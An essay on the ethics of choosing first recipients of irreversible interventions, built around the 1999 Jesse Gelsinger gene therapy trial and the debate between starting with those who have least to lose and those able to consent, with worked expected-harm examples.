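# Who should go first: choosing the early recipients of dangerous, irreversible interventions

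## The problem of choosing first recipients, and the 1999 trial that exposed it

The first recipients of a new intervention are the people, groups or places that receive it before anyone knows its risks in real use. If an ordinary drug harms its first recipients, they can often recover once doctors stop the drug and the body clears it. Stopping does not undo a gene therapy, an edit to an embryo, a pig organ transplant or the release of a mosquito engineered to spread its genes through a wild population. Somebody still has to go first, and doctors, regulators and philosophers disagree about who that should be.

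Much of the disagreement goes back to a small trial at the University of Pennsylvania, in which an 18-year-old volunteer named Jesse Gelsinger died in September 1999. Steinbrook, in *The Gelsinger Case*, ranks his death among the defining cases in the recent history of research on humans. The case is best known for the rules that were broken, but the investigators had also faced a real choice between two groups of patients, and they made it for stated reasons years before anything went wrong.

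### Dying newborns or mildly ill adults

Ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) is a liver enzyme that helps turn ammonia, a waste product of protein, into urea, which the body can excrete. In people with OTC deficiency, ammonia builds up in the blood and can damage the brain. The deficiency affects between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 80,000 people. Males are usually affected more severely because the gene is on the X chromosome.

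The disease has two broad forms. A boy with no working enzyme falls into a coma within days of birth and dies without treatment, and most survivors have severe cognitive damage. Someone with a partial deficiency can reach adulthood on a low-protein diet and drugs that remove excess nitrogen. Gelsinger had the partial form because only some of his cells carried the faulty gene. Even so, he took nearly 50 pills a day, according to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), and nine months before the trial he had been in a coma and on a ventilator. He recovered, and by 1999 his disease seemed to be under control. A liver transplant is still the only cure (Seker Yilmaz and Gissen, 2023, *Genetic Therapy Approaches for Ornithine Transcarbamylase Deficiency*), but it requires major surgery and lifelong immune suppression.

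James Wilson, who directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, and Mark Batshaw, a paediatrician who had pioneered the drug-and-diet treatment, wanted to deliver a working OTC gene to the liver. Their carrier, or vector, was an adenovirus (a type of cold virus) from which they had deleted the genes it needs to multiply. They planned a first-in-human trial to find a safe dose. Nobody expected direct benefit, meaning an improvement in the participants' own health.

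At first the investigators meant to enrol dying newborns. Arthur Caplan, a leading bioethicist in Wilson's own department, advised them to use adults with the mild form of the disease instead. By Wilson's account, families of affected children and outside specialists in metabolic disease gave the same advice. One reason was that a newborn's parents would have to decide whether to consent while their child was in danger of death or brain damage, which Wilson (2009), in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, calls "coercive". The other was that doctors would struggle to tell a side effect from the disease in a baby who was already dying.

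The plan then went to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a federal body that at the time had to approve every gene transfer study. It approved the trial in December 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Some members objected to enrolling people with mild disease, and some to infusing large amounts of the vector directly into the liver's blood supply. One reviewer would have found it more acceptable to give the treatment through a vein to children with life-threatening deficiency. Wilson later wrote that the oversight bodies "fully endorsed" the choice of adults. That seems too strong, since five of the seventeen members did not vote yes, although people abstain for many reasons.

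### Eighteen people, six doses

Between April 1997 and September 1999, the team infused the vector into 18 people. They increased the dose through six levels, each roughly three times the one before, from 2 × 10⁹ to 6 × 10¹¹ virus particles per kilogram of body weight. They paused between participants to watch for harm and sent the accumulated data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before each increase.

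Sources differ on the size of the dose groups. *Investigators Ponder What Went Wrong*, in The Scientist, reports six groups of three, which is also how Wilson describes the design, while Steinbrook and a recent review, *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases*, give groups of three or four. The second version fits better with Gelsinger being the 18th person treated and only the second to receive the top dose. The first five groups therefore held 16 people, so one of them must have had four. Gelsinger's code number was 019, but Wilson says explicitly that the team dosed 18 volunteers, so one number presumably went to someone who never received the vector.

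The first person at the top dose, a 19-year-old woman, had a fever, flu-like symptoms and some temporary laboratory abnormalities. Gelsinger received the same dose per kilogram on 13 September. The clinical report on his death, *Fatal systemic inflammatory response syndrome in a ornithine transcarbamylase deficient patient* (2003), records that about 18 hours later he became jaundiced and his mental state changed, signs that none of the first 17 participants had shown. Inflammation spread through his body, his blood clotted abnormally and his organs failed. He died 98 hours after the infusion. Across the trial, the gene reached about 1% of liver cells.

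### What came out afterwards

Federal investigators found that Gelsinger should not have been in the trial on the day of his infusion, because his liver was not working well enough. Part of the dispute was about his blood ammonia, which the protocol capped at 70 micromoles per litre, a limit the team had earlier raised from 50. Wilson explains that the readings hovered around the limit, as they do in this disease, and that the clinicians thought the excess unimportant. He concedes that the protocol did not allow them to make that judgement.

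Two other failures bear more directly on whether anyone should have received the top dose. Earlier participants had liver abnormalities severe enough that the protocol required the team to halt the study, but the team neither halted it nor promptly told the FDA. The consent form also omitted the deaths of rhesus monkeys given high doses of earlier versions of the vector. It did say that liver failure was possible and might lead to a transplant, but the monkey deaths and the earlier participants' liver results would have made that possibility much more concrete.

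Gelsinger seems to have understood that the trial was for other people's benefit, since he told his father that he might die and help doctors save sick babies. His father, Paul, had come away from conversations with Batshaw believing that the treatment was working. He learned only at a public meeting three months after his son's death that it had never shown any efficacy in humans. Paul's mistake is closely related to what research ethicists call the therapeutic misconception, a participant's mistaken belief that a study is designed to treat them.

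Wilson and his family also held a 30% non-voting stake in Genovo, a company that had rights to his discoveries and was paying his institute more than $4 million a year. The consent form disclosed a financial interest in one sentence, with no amounts. Wilson has denied that money influenced clinical decisions, though he came to think that nobody in his position could prove it had not. In January 2000 the FDA shut down the institute's trials. In 2005 the university and Batshaw's hospital each settled with the government for a little over half a million dollars, without accepting its allegations, and Wilson agreed to restrictions on his human research until 2010.

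The reporting problem went far beyond Penn. Distillations reports that in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill, and researchers had reported only 39 of those cases promptly. The usual justification for exposing a few people early is that others will learn from what happens to them, but when an illness goes unreported, the next volunteer faces the same danger without that knowledge.

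None of this settles whether mildly affected adults were the right people to start with, because a team that kept every rule might still have given the top dose to another adult who was managing on diet and drugs. Critics have said that the reviewers cared too much about consent and too little about limiting harm. Wilson himself writes that he has "questioned the wisdom of this decision", but adds that starting with sicker, younger patients raises different ethical dilemmas. Infants with the severe form have since received genetic treatments. Steinbrook thinks the investigators were in a no-win position because each option could be both defended and attacked.

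### What cannot be undone

An irreversible intervention has effects that stopping it cannot undo. Some interventions change a body, as when a surgeon replaces an organ. Heritable editing changes a lineage, because it alters the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm and the change can pass to descendants. Releasing modified animals changes an environment once they are breeding in it. Publishing a method or releasing an AI capability changes what other people know, and withdrawing it does not take back what they have learned. Changes to environments and to public knowledge create third-party risk, which falls on people who neither receive the intervention nor agree to it.

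Even within a single body, effects can differ in how long they last. A Distillations article calls gene therapies "basically permanent" and describes the Penn virus as inserting the OTC gene into the patient's chromosomes. *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects*, a later review, reports instead that genes carried by adenoviruses stay outside the chromosomes, so dividing cells can lose them over time. In mice, an early version of the vector corrected the metabolic defect for only several weeks to a month.

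So the new gene might well have faded, but the infusion was irreversible in other ways. Doctors could not remove the particles once the immune system had begun to react. According to the consent form, one dose would also probably prime the immune system to destroy the vector the next time, so a participant might never be able to receive it as a treatment, even if the research succeeded. People who go first can therefore lose the chance to benefit from the treatment they helped test.

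### Ignorance before risk

Such a trial involves more than risk. *A theoretical framework for early human studies* (Kimmelman, 2012) uses decision science's distinction between risk, where one can list the possible outcomes and put a reasonable probability on each, and ignorance, where one cannot. Late trials mostly deal with risk, while early trials are meant to turn ignorance into risk. Kimmelman separates three things that investigators don't know at the start, and all three were problems in the Penn trial.

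Researchers may not know which outcomes are possible. The Penn team had seen hepatitis in animals about a week after infusion, and severe liver damage with a clotting disorder in monkeys given the highest dose. Gelsinger had a sudden inflammatory response, which Wilson describes as different from the toxicity in the other participants and in the animals.

They may also be unable to say how likely an outcome is. The team set the top human dose 17 times lower than the dose of an older vector that had caused severe toxicity in monkeys. Because the newer vector looked gentler in mice, they believed the true safety margin was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Baboons given the planned top dose had only minor, passing abnormalities. These margins compare doses and don't estimate the chance that a person would die.

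The human results were also weak evidence that the top dose was safe. Batshaw told The Scientist that the team had felt "very good" because the signs of liver toxicity weren't rising with the dose. But if a fatal reaction struck one person in ten, all seventeen participants would still escape it about 17% of the time (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17), and most of them had received much smaller doses. The evidence about the top dose came from one woman, and even a reaction that affects half of recipients has a 50% chance of not appearing in a single person.

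Kimmelman's third kind of ignorance concerns how to give the treatment: the dose, route, timing, choice of patient and monitoring. At Penn, for example, the investigators first agreed with the advisory committee to infuse the vector into the general bloodstream. In 1997 the FDA asked them to go back to the liver artery, reasoning that the vector would end up in the liver anyway and that direct delivery might keep it from travelling elsewhere. Nobody told the committee. After the death, a report from the National Institutes of Health suggested that the large dose had quickly saturated the liver and then spilled into the rest of the body. The committee and the FDA had both reasoned carefully about the route, but there were not yet any human data that could settle the question.

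Ten years after the trial, Wilson still could not explain why Gelsinger had reacted so differently from the woman treated before him. Gelsinger had more antibodies against the virus than she did, which suggested an earlier natural infection, but animal experiments had failed to reproduce such a large difference in reaction. By 2019, according to Distillations, Wilson's group had concluded that an earlier infection was probably the cause.

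### Why a sequence, and who pays for it

An invented example shows why anyone should take the first doses if they are so dangerous, and why researchers hold back most of the people who are willing. Suppose 100 people could receive an untried treatment. It has a 0.6 probability of working, which is worth +1 to each person who gets it, and a 0.4 probability of doing harm, which is worth −2 to each. It either helps everyone who gets it or harms them all, because the uncertainty is about the treatment and not about the individuals.

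The baseline for these values is what would happen to the recipient without the intervention. Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss from that baseline multiplied by its probability, which here is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per person. The expected gain is 0.6, so each recipient loses 0.2 on average.

- Treating all 100 at once has an expected value of 100 × (−0.2) = −20.
- Treating nobody has a value of 0.
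- Treating 10, learning the truth, and treating the other 90 only if the treatment works has an expected value of 10 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 90 = −2 + 54 = +52.

Treating recipients in sequence can turn a bad gamble into a good one. In medicine, this is usually done with dose groups. AI developers do something similar with staged release, which gives a capability to successive groups of users and includes a decision before each new stage, and with trusted access, which gives vetted users a capability withheld from the general public.

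The whole gain, though, goes to the 90 people who wait. The first 10 still expect to lose 2 between them, as they would have if everyone had gone at once. A smaller first group raises the total expected value, which is 60 − 0.8*n* with *n* people in that group, so a single first recipient would bring it to 59.2. But the example assumes that the first group's results reveal the truth, and at Penn the results from 17 people had not.

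Kimmelman would object to treating the +52 as decisive. He argues that early trials have to find out which doses are too weak and which are too strong, so investigators should expect some participants to receive useless or harmful treatment even in a well-run programme, though nobody knows beforehand which ones. He also holds that justice forbids using a benefit to one patient to justify harm to another, so the hope of therapy cannot justify the risks of an early trial. He does not conclude that such trials are wrong, but he thinks people must be willing to defend them as research that may kill a participant without having offered treatment.

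The example also gives all 100 people identical stakes, but real candidates differ in ways that matter to the ethical question of who the 10 should be. For someone close to death, the −2 might be a much smaller loss. Someone else might understand the odds and accept them, have a body from which researchers could learn more, or belong to a group that has already carried too many burdens of this kind.

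### A map of the answers

van Kempen, de Vries and colleagues (2025), in *Who should be included in first-in-human trials?*, collected the answers that scholars and researchers have given. They searched six databases and a university library, which yielded 2,602 publications and 204 books, and after screening these and following up references they kept 80 publications. From those they extracted 181 reasons for or against including six kinds of participant: healthy volunteers, patients in general, patients with less advanced disease, patients with more advanced disease, vulnerable populations, and diverse groups. They sorted the reasons under six themes, namely avoiding harm, doing good, scientific value, efficiency, respect for persons, and justice. Some of the most common reasons run as follows.

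| Position | A reason given for it | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer patients with more advanced disease | They have the least to lose | 21 |
| Prefer patients with more advanced disease | Their relative risk is lower | 14 |
| Prefer patients with less advanced disease | Sicker patients are more prone to the therapeutic misconception | 15 |
| Prefer patients with less advanced disease | Sicker patients yield poorer data | 14 |
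| Prefer patients to healthy volunteers | Healthy volunteers face disproportionate risk | 15 |
| Prefer healthy volunteers to patients | They yield better data | 9 |
| Exclude vulnerable people, such as children | Their capacity to consent may be limited | 17 |
| Include diverse groups | Risks and benefits fall more fairly | 7 |

The argument at Penn fits this table fairly well. The committee member who preferred dying children as recipients took a position close to the first row, while the case for adults rested on concerns about consent and data quality.

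The counts in the last column don't measure how strong the reasons are. Van Kempen and colleagues described the reasons without grading them, because no accepted instrument for doing so exists. Many of the reasons came with no supporting argument, and most authors named no moral theory or method. The 21 publications counted for "least to lose" include two articles by the same author, Dresser, so the publications are not all independent. Some considerations also appear on both sides. Three publications claim that patients with advanced disease are *less* prone to the therapeutic misconception, partly because they have lived with their diagnosis for longer. Many authors count on benefits to participants, even though first-in-human trials typically give doses too low to treat anything, in order to establish safety.

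A count of publications shows how common a reason is, not how strong it is. Six publications favour healthy volunteers because recruiting them is faster and easier. Only one says that patients with advanced disease may lose no chance of survival by taking part. If that is true of a particular trial, it should weigh more than any number of remarks about recruitment.

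## The case for starting with those who have least to lose

In 2001, less than two years after Gelsinger's death, the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that the OTC trial had started with the wrong people. He thought that if anyone received the vector, it should have been newborns with the lethal form of the disease, because they had so little to lose.

He traced the mistake to the way committees review research. Committees have to check both that the expected harm to participants is reasonable and that participants give valid consent, and Savulescu thought they had become so preoccupied with consent that they were neglecting harm. He reconstructed the reasoning behind the adult trial roughly like this: the trial might kill someone, so it is better to run it on people who can accept that risk than on people who can't. His answer was that consent does nothing to reduce the harm. If a committee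 can choose between a group with more to lose and a group with less, it should choose the group with less, however willing the others are. (He wrote as if an ethics committee had talked Wilson into using adults, though by Wilson's account the advice came from others.)

Savulescu also doubted that fuller disclosure would have prevented a death. Gelsinger knew that the trial wouldn't cure him and might hurt him, and he was so keen to take part that he tried to enrol at 17 and came back when he turned 18. If a franker consent form had put him off, someone else would have volunteered. Savulescu points out that when Barney Clark received the first permanent artificial heart, a healthy person offered his own heart. Since there will nearly always be a volunteer, someone other than the volunteer has to decide whether the harm is reasonable.

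He argued only about who should have been in the trial if it went ahead, and left open whether it should have. Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu (2016), in *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing*, later put the principle in a general form, arguing that the first trials of gene editing in embryos that will be born should involve diseases that kill soon after birth, because "little is lost" if the technique proves lethal. Parents would have to consent, and reviewers would have to weigh the value of a participant's own consent against the reduction in expected harm.

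The principle ranks candidates as well as separating the dying from everyone else. After the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited healthy embryos, the biologist David Baltimore reportedly suggested that embryos with Huntington's disease or Tay-Sachs disease would have made more sense. In a comment beneath Savulescu's *The Fundamental Ethical Flaw in Jiankui He's Alleged Gene Editing Experiment*, a writer who is evidently Savulescu himself objects to the choice of Huntington's because people with it usually have about 40 good years before they fall ill. He adds that Tay-Sachs leaves less to lose because it begins early in life, and that an even more severe disorder would be a better place to start.

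### Putting numbers on the loss

Savulescu separates the chance of a bad outcome from the expected harm. Two people can face the same chance of dying and lose very different amounts if they die. Let *B* be the value of the life a recipient would have without the intervention (the baseline), *Vᵢ* the value of their life under a bad outcome *i*, and *pᵢ* the probability of that outcome. Then:

expected harm = Σ *pᵢ* × (*B* − *Vᵢ*), counting only outcomes worse than the baseline.

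If death is the only bad outcome and has a value of zero, the expected loss is the risk of death multiplied by the value of the life ahead.

Savulescu's illustration uses quality-adjusted life years, which multiply each year of life by a score between 0 (death) and 1 (perfect health). He scored Gelsinger's life at 0.8, assumed Gelsinger had 50 years left, and put the risk of death at 1 in 10,000. The expected harm is 0.8 × 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.004 quality-adjusted years, or about a day and a half of healthy life. He put the harm to a newborn who was going to die anyway at zero, and asked why anyone would prefer a small expected harm to none.

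He called his risk estimate conservative because Gelsinger's was the first death in nearly 400 gene therapy trials with over 4,000 patients. But one death in 4,000 patients is a higher rate than 1 in 10,000. Gelsinger had also received more virus particles than anyone in an earlier trial, so the average for the whole field is a poor guide to his risk. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, but it becomes much more pressing if the risk is large.

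Suppose an untried treatment has a 5% chance of killing whoever receives it. An adult with a mild form of the disease has 60 good years ahead, while a newborn with the lethal form has one.

- The adult's expected harm is 0.05 × 60 = 3 years.
- The newborn's expected harm is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 years, or about 18 days.

The adult stands to lose 60 times as much from the same risk, so researchers could enrol 60 newborns before the total expected loss matched that of one adult. If death is the only possible harm, a higher risk to newborns would not strengthen the case for starting with the adult, because even a newborn certain to die from the treatment would lose 1 year, less than the adult's expected loss of 3 years.

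### Did the newborns really have nothing to lose?

In the example, both baselines are known, but in the OTC trial neither was that clear. Savulescu describes the mild disease as compatible with a normal life expectancy, but Gelsinger's recent coma suggests that 50 more years at 0.8 may have been optimistic. Some newborns with the severe form survive with treatment.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that with existing care one newborn in four would live another 40 good years and the rest would die almost at once. The average newborn's baseline is then 10 years, and a 5% risk of death means an expected loss of half a year. That is still only a sixth of the adult's loss, so the ranking doesn't change, but the newborn does have something to lose. Savulescu's 2001 paper moves rather quickly from the premise that a baby is "very likely" to die to the conclusion that the baby cannot be harmed.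 The later phrase "little is lost" is easier to defend.

Philosophers also disagree about what harm is. Savulescu uses a counterfactual account, on which people are harmed if they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Fritzsche and Unruh (2026) compare it with two other accounts in *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics*. On a temporal account, people are harmed if they are worse off than they were before. On a non-comparative account, they are harmed if they are badly off, whatever the alternative.

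A standard problem for the counterfactual account is the pre-empted punch. Ana punches Bob and gives him a swollen eye, but if she hadn't, Celia would have punched him with the same result. Bob is no worse off than he would have been, so on this account he wasn't harmed, although most people would say he plainly was. A treatment that kills a baby shortly before the disease would have done so looks rather similar.

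Fritzsche and Unruh don't think such cases are decisive, and every account they discuss has counterexamples. For the choice of first recipients, I think it is safest to concede the point about Bob and see what remains of the argument.

A team that kills a dying baby may well have harmed the baby and may be responsible for the death, but it has taken away weeks or months of life, rather than the decades a mildly ill adult would lose.

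### When the bad outcome is survival

A treatment can also partly work, keeping alive a baby who would otherwise have died but leaving the child in lasting pain. If that life is worse than no life at all, death is no longer the worst outcome, and a newborn who would live only one year without treatment has much more than that year to lose.

Suppose the prolonged life of suffering has a value of −10 years. The newborn's loss from the baseline is then 1 − (−10) = 11 years. The adult's expected harm is still 3 years, so the newborn's expected harm is greater once the chance of this outcome exceeds 3 ÷ 11, or about 27%. The threshold depends heavily on how bad the life is.

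| Value of the prolonged life | Newborn's loss if it happens | Probability above which the newborn's expected harm exceeds the adult's |
|---|---|---|
| −2 years | 3 years | Never |
| −5 years | 6 years | 50% |
| −10 years | 11 years | 27% |
| −30 years | 31 years | 10% |

The reversal happens only if the adult doesn't face the same danger. An adult with 60 good years ahead who ended up in the −10 state would lose 70 years, so at equal probabilities the adult always has more to lose. But the probabilities might differ, because the newborn can be rescued from death into a terrible condition, while the adult was going to live anyway. The more effective the treatment is at preventing death without preventing damage, the more likely such a rescue becomes.

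Gyngell and colleagues accept that side effects of embryo editing could make a life not worth living, though they expect such cases to be extremely rare under sensible regulation. They can point to testing during pregnancy as a safeguard, but a team treating a newborn no longer has that option. The worry is fairly concrete in OTC deficiency, because ammonia can injure the brain within days, and a gene that starts working after that would save a child who already has brain damage. Even so, severe cognitive damage is not the same as a life of suffering, and it would be a mistake to score every disabled survivor at −10.

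People may disagree about such a score even when they agree on the medical facts. Fritzsche and Unruh imagine a man whom doctors can keep alive after a major stroke, but with permanent cognitive and physical impairments. His neurologist compares his condition with death and sees no harm in continuing treatment. His partner compares it with his life before the stroke and does see harm. An ethicist who considers only how badly off he is now also sees harm. Parents, doctors and reviewers could disagree in the same way about a newborn, who cannot tell them how the life feels.

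Doctors can't reverse a gene therapy, but a research team can reduce the danger by agreeing with parents beforehand when to withdraw life support. Whether that keeps the probability of bad survival below the threshold depends on the disease and the treatment. Savulescu's ranking therefore needs an estimate of how often the treatment will produce bad survival, a figure nobody has before a first-in-human trial.

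### Comfort, time and a good death

People close to death can lose more than years of life. Van Kempen and colleagues collected reasons against enrolling patients with more advanced disease, including that a trial may worsen the disease, interrupt treatment that relieves symptoms, take up time the patient can't spare, or interfere with a healthy dying process. Four publications state explicitly that these patients can still suffer serious losses.

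All of this fits into the formula and can matter a good deal. Suppose a trial would keep the newborn with one year left to live in intensive care for two weeks, and that those weeks have no value to the child or the family. The loss is about 0.04 years, nearly as much as the 0.05 years expected from the 5% risk of death, because the two weeks are certain to be lost. A team that considered only mortality would miss almost half of the expected harm.

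The newborn's total is still only 0.09 years, compared with 3 for the adult. So the objection is mainly a reason to make trials less burdensome for dying people, unless the last weeks of life are worth far more than ordinary weeks. They might be, to someone who wants to be at home or needs to say goodbye.

### A licence for reckless trials

More disturbingly, if certain death for the newborn is a smaller loss under the formula than a 5% risk to the adult, then almost any trial looks acceptable as long as the participants are close enough to death. A committee that knows who would lose least must still decide whether anyone should go first.

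Savulescu has an answer, because he treats the ranking as only one part of research ethics. Researchers must also minimise risks and make sure that the benefits are proportionate. But this relies heavily on a judgement that ethics committees are poorly equipped to make. *Ethics of Early Clinical Trials of Bio-Artificial Organs* (Bunnik, de Jongh and Massey, 2022) reports a lecture in which Kimmelman said that sponsors sometimes launch trials without a good prospect of success, that regulators leave the weighing of risks and benefits to ethics committees, and that the committees have little guidance on when a treatment is promising enough to try. At a minimum, committees need solid laboratory evidence, such as results confirmed in several relevant kinds of animal.

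Patients can't be relied on to refuse a bad trial either. In *The patient's view on rare disease trial design*, an interview study, people affected by life-threatening or untreatable rare diseases said they felt they had no choice but to take part. One said patients are "inclined to consent to practically anything". Most interviewees also said they weighed the risks and benefits before joining a trial. But someone who sees death as the only alternative will accept very poor odds, and a researcher with a weak treatment could take advantage of that.

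A related complaint is that the formula measures loss in years, so the less time people have left, the less their deaths count. A defender could reply that the ranking concerns only the size of a loss, and that a dying person has the same claim as anyone else to care, honesty and protection from needless risk. That seems right as far as it goes, but it is less convincing if the same people always take the risks and others get the benefits. *Ethical considerations of neuro-oncology trial design in the era of precision medicine* warns investigators against repeatedly enrolling the most desperate patients to test a therapy and then giving healthier patients priority for it. At Penn, the newborns would at least have been taking risks for other newborns with the same disease.

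### Less to lose, less to gain

Eleven of the publications that van Kempen and colleagues reviewed say that patients with more advanced disease have less to gain. This is often true of people *late* in a disease, who already have damage that no treatment will repair, but it needn't be true of people with a *severe form* who are treated early.

Suppose the invented treatment also has a 10% chance of working. For a patient with late-stage cancer and one year to live, success might add a year, an expected gain of 0.1 years. For the newborn, success might mean 60 good years instead of 1, an expected gain of 5.9 years. Both face 0.05 years of expected harm, so the newborn is a far better candidate. For the mildly affected adult, freedom from pills and a strict diet might be worth 6 good years, an expected gain of 0.6 years, which is much less than the 3 years of expected harm.

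But early trials rarely offer a 10% chance of success. Bobier (2024), in *Risky first-in-human clinical trials on medically fragile persons*, stresses that their primary goal is knowledge, not benefit to participants. Caplan reportedly said that curing anyone in a trial like Penn's would be a miracle. If the chance of success is close to zero, the newborn's large potential gain disappears and only the small expected harm remains.

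This creates a difficulty for Savulescu, whose 2018 essay says that research on people who can't consent is ethical if the risk is minimal or the benefits are proportional to it. Since the Penn trial offered no expected benefit, enrolling newborns would have passed his test only if their expected harm was minimal. That depends on accepting that a risk of death is minimal for someone who is dying. His argument is much stronger for a trial whose first dose could plausibly save the baby.

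### Other treatments and public trust

One argument for starting with the gravely ill, regardless of how many years they have left, is that patients who have run out of options don't give up another treatment by joining a trial. Those with milder disease might miss something that works better, or might have recovered without treatment. Dresser (2009), in *First-in-Human Trial Participants*, notes that critics made a similar point about TGN1412, an experimental drug that harmed healthy volunteers in London in 2006. The drug was meant for leukaemia and autoimmune disease, and the critics thought the researchers should have recruited patients in whom approved therapies had failed.

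Some authors reply that people with milder disease can usually go back to proven treatments after a trial. That is much less true of an irreversible intervention than of a drug that the body clears, because an irreversible intervention may rule out the standard treatment or leave damage that makes it less effective. So the argument about alternatives is strongest for interventions that can't be undone, provided the patients really have no alternative, which isn't the case for a newborn who could have a liver transplant.

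Another argument concerns the future of the field. In the lecture that Bunnik and colleagues describe, Kimmelman said that starting with severely ill patients who lack satisfactory alternatives helps to avoid dramatic outcomes and the crises of confidence that follow. He sees medical research as a web of people who have to trust one another. If a shocking death breaks that trust, patients who were never in the trial may wait longer for a treatment.

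Gelsinger's death affected other trials. Less than three weeks later, BioCentury's *First, do no harm* (1999) warned that a single death could undermine confidence in gene therapy generally. In May 2001, CMAJ listed a lawsuit, a government investigation, delays to some other trials and a new regulatory process among the consequences. Gelsinger's mild disease was part of what made his death so shocking, and a commentary from the time, Progress Educational Trust's *a tragic death that should not deter gene therapy researchers*, called his sacrifice "particularly acute" for that reason. In a 2017 lecture that ended with a picture of Gelsinger, He Jiankui warned that one failure might kill the whole field, but he later edited healthy embryos.

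It is hard to say how much of the damage came from the choice of participants. According to BioCentury, the death was especially harmful to confidence because the team might have prevented it by following its own protocol. The public also later learned about the monkey deaths, the unreported liver results and Wilson's stake in Genovo. A newborn's death in the same badly run trial could also have caused outrage. Starting with very sick patients can also harm a field's reputation, because many of them will die whatever the researchers do, and their deaths may make a promising treatment look like a failure.

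Trust can also survive for bad reasons, such as when the public doesn't learn of a death. Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene therapy trial characterised by hype and hubris* relays a report in Science about a child in China whose death after gene editing for a condition that was not life-threatening remained hidden from the public. If people are less shocked when a dying patient dies in a trial, they may also be less likely to ask if the treatment was responsible. A field that starts with the gravely ill to protect its reputation therefore has to investigate and report their deaths as thoroughly as it would the deaths of healthier people.

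## The case for starting with those who can consent

Someone can accept that newborns had less to lose in the Penn trial and still think adults should have gone first. Nobody expected the vector to help the people who received it, so any risk they ran was for others. An adult can choose to run that risk, just as they can choose to give away their own money, but a newborn can't. Parents who enrol a newborn in such a trial are giving away something that belongs to the child.

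Parents make dangerous decisions for their children, but they are supposed to make them for the child's good. The parents of a baby with OTC deficiency can agree to a liver transplant that might kill the baby, because it also offers the baby a better life. They would have much less justification for accepting a smaller risk that could only help babies born later. So the argument for starting with adults is strongest in trials with no prospect of direct benefit, like Penn's, and weakens as that prospect improves.

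Preferring adults can also increase the expected harm. In the invented example of a treatment with a 5% risk of death, the mildly ill adult could expect to lose 3 years of life and the dying newborn 0.05, so choosing the adult means accepting 60 times as much expected harm. A defender could say that consent determines whether researchers may expose a person to the risk at all, so it shouldn't be weighed against years of life. But few people hold this without exceptions. Research rules commonly let parents enrol children in studies that carry very little risk and no benefit to the child, such as one that takes an extra blood sample. Part of the disagreement is therefore over how small a risk must be before the recipient's own consent is unnecessary.

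### Caplan on the parents of dying children

Arthur Caplan based his advice to the Penn team on how having a dying child affects parents' judgement. He repeated the point some years later in *Medical Research on the Edge*, a comment on a newspaper series about children with Tay-Sachs disease and transplants of stem cells from umbilical cord blood. He wrote that such parents are not in a strong position to give truly informed consent to a new intervention, and called fatal disease in a child "a hugely 'coercive' factor" in their decisions.

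Caplan put "coercive" in quotation marks, presumably because nobody is threatening the parents. A doctor who offers a new treatment gives them a new option, but they may feel unable to refuse it. NYU Langone Health's teaching guide *Gene Therapy Research & the Case of Jesse Gelsinger* raises the slightly different concern that parents might not understand that the experiment was very risky and would probably not help their baby. A better explanation might help those parents, but not parents who already understand this and still feel that they can't say no.

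On its own, Caplan's argument seems to rule out too much. Parents are just as desperate when a surgeon offers their baby a transplant, and nobody concludes that their consent is worthless. The argument needs the earlier point about who benefits. Desperate parents may agree to anything, and that matters much more when doctors are offering a trial that can't help the child than when they are offering the child's best chance.

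There is also little evidence about how parents decide. In the review by van Kempen and colleagues, 17 publications express doubt that members of vulnerable groups can give proper consent, but only one applies this to the parents of dying infants. *Lay persons' perception of the requirements for research* suggests, only as a possibility, that parents who enrol sick children mistake research for treatment because their hopes are so high.

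KJ Muldoon, an infant, received a gene therapy customised for him in 2025. According to WORLD's *A breakthrough for baby KJ*, doctors had recommended comfort care, and his parents told The New York Times that they loved him and did not want him to suffer. They were evidently thinking about more than whether he would survive. But they are only one family, and the treatment was meant to help their son, so we can infer little from their experience about how parents would respond to a trial like Penn's.

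Caplan's later remarks complicate his position. In WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still*, he said that people have since worked harder to make consent forms for first trials state "about as loudly as you can" that researchers expect no benefit. He also said he wasn't sure participants read the forms, and that "we are too risk averse". If adults don't read the forms either, their main advantage over parents is that the risk is theirs to take and they are under less pressure to take it. That still supports choosing adults, but it gives little assurance that they know what they are agreeing to.

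Caplan and Wilson both wrote about improving consent in a 2008 issue of the journal *Human Gene Therapy*, after Jolee Mohr, a 36-year-old woman, died following an experimental gene therapy for rheumatoid arthritis. Alan Milstein, the lawyer for both the Mohr and Gelsinger families, was unimpressed because both writers had been defendants in the Gelsinger case. Katsnelson reports in *Fixing gene therapy trials* that Milstein complained that the Penn consent form compared gene therapy to a taxi delivering a healthy gene. He thought even the name "gene therapy" was misleading, because transferring a gene may not provide any therapy.

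### Jonas's order of recruitment

In *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an experiment uses a person as a sample, which is acceptable only if the person has both given permission and made the experiment's purpose their own. He therefore ranked possible volunteers by how well they understand the research, how strongly they share its aim and how free they are to refuse. Scientists come first, followed by other people who are well informed, committed and independent. People who know little or depend on others come last, and researchers should be most reluctant to use them. Jonas knew that this order was inconvenient, because the people at the bottom are often the easiest to recruit.

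At a 2002 meeting of the US President's Council on Bioethics (transcript archived at Louisiana State University), a speaker described Jonas's ideal as scientists recruiting themselves. The speaker complained that the idea of identifying with an experiment's purpose "seems to have gotten lost" because people now think of consent only as permission.

Jonas also held that sick people should take part only in research on their own disease, and that nobody has a duty to volunteer except in a widespread medical emergency. He was willing to accept slower medical progress as a result.

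Gelsinger would have ranked fairly high in this order because he had the disease and wanted to save babies who had it more severely, but many cancer patients would not. CancerNetwork's *Realities of Phase I Clinical Trials May Not Match Patient Expectations* describes a survey of people considering phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety and dose. It collected questionnaires from 396 people before their consultation and 301 afterwards. The chance that their tumour would shrink was the most important motivation for 84%, while 38% mentioned that the research might benefit others.

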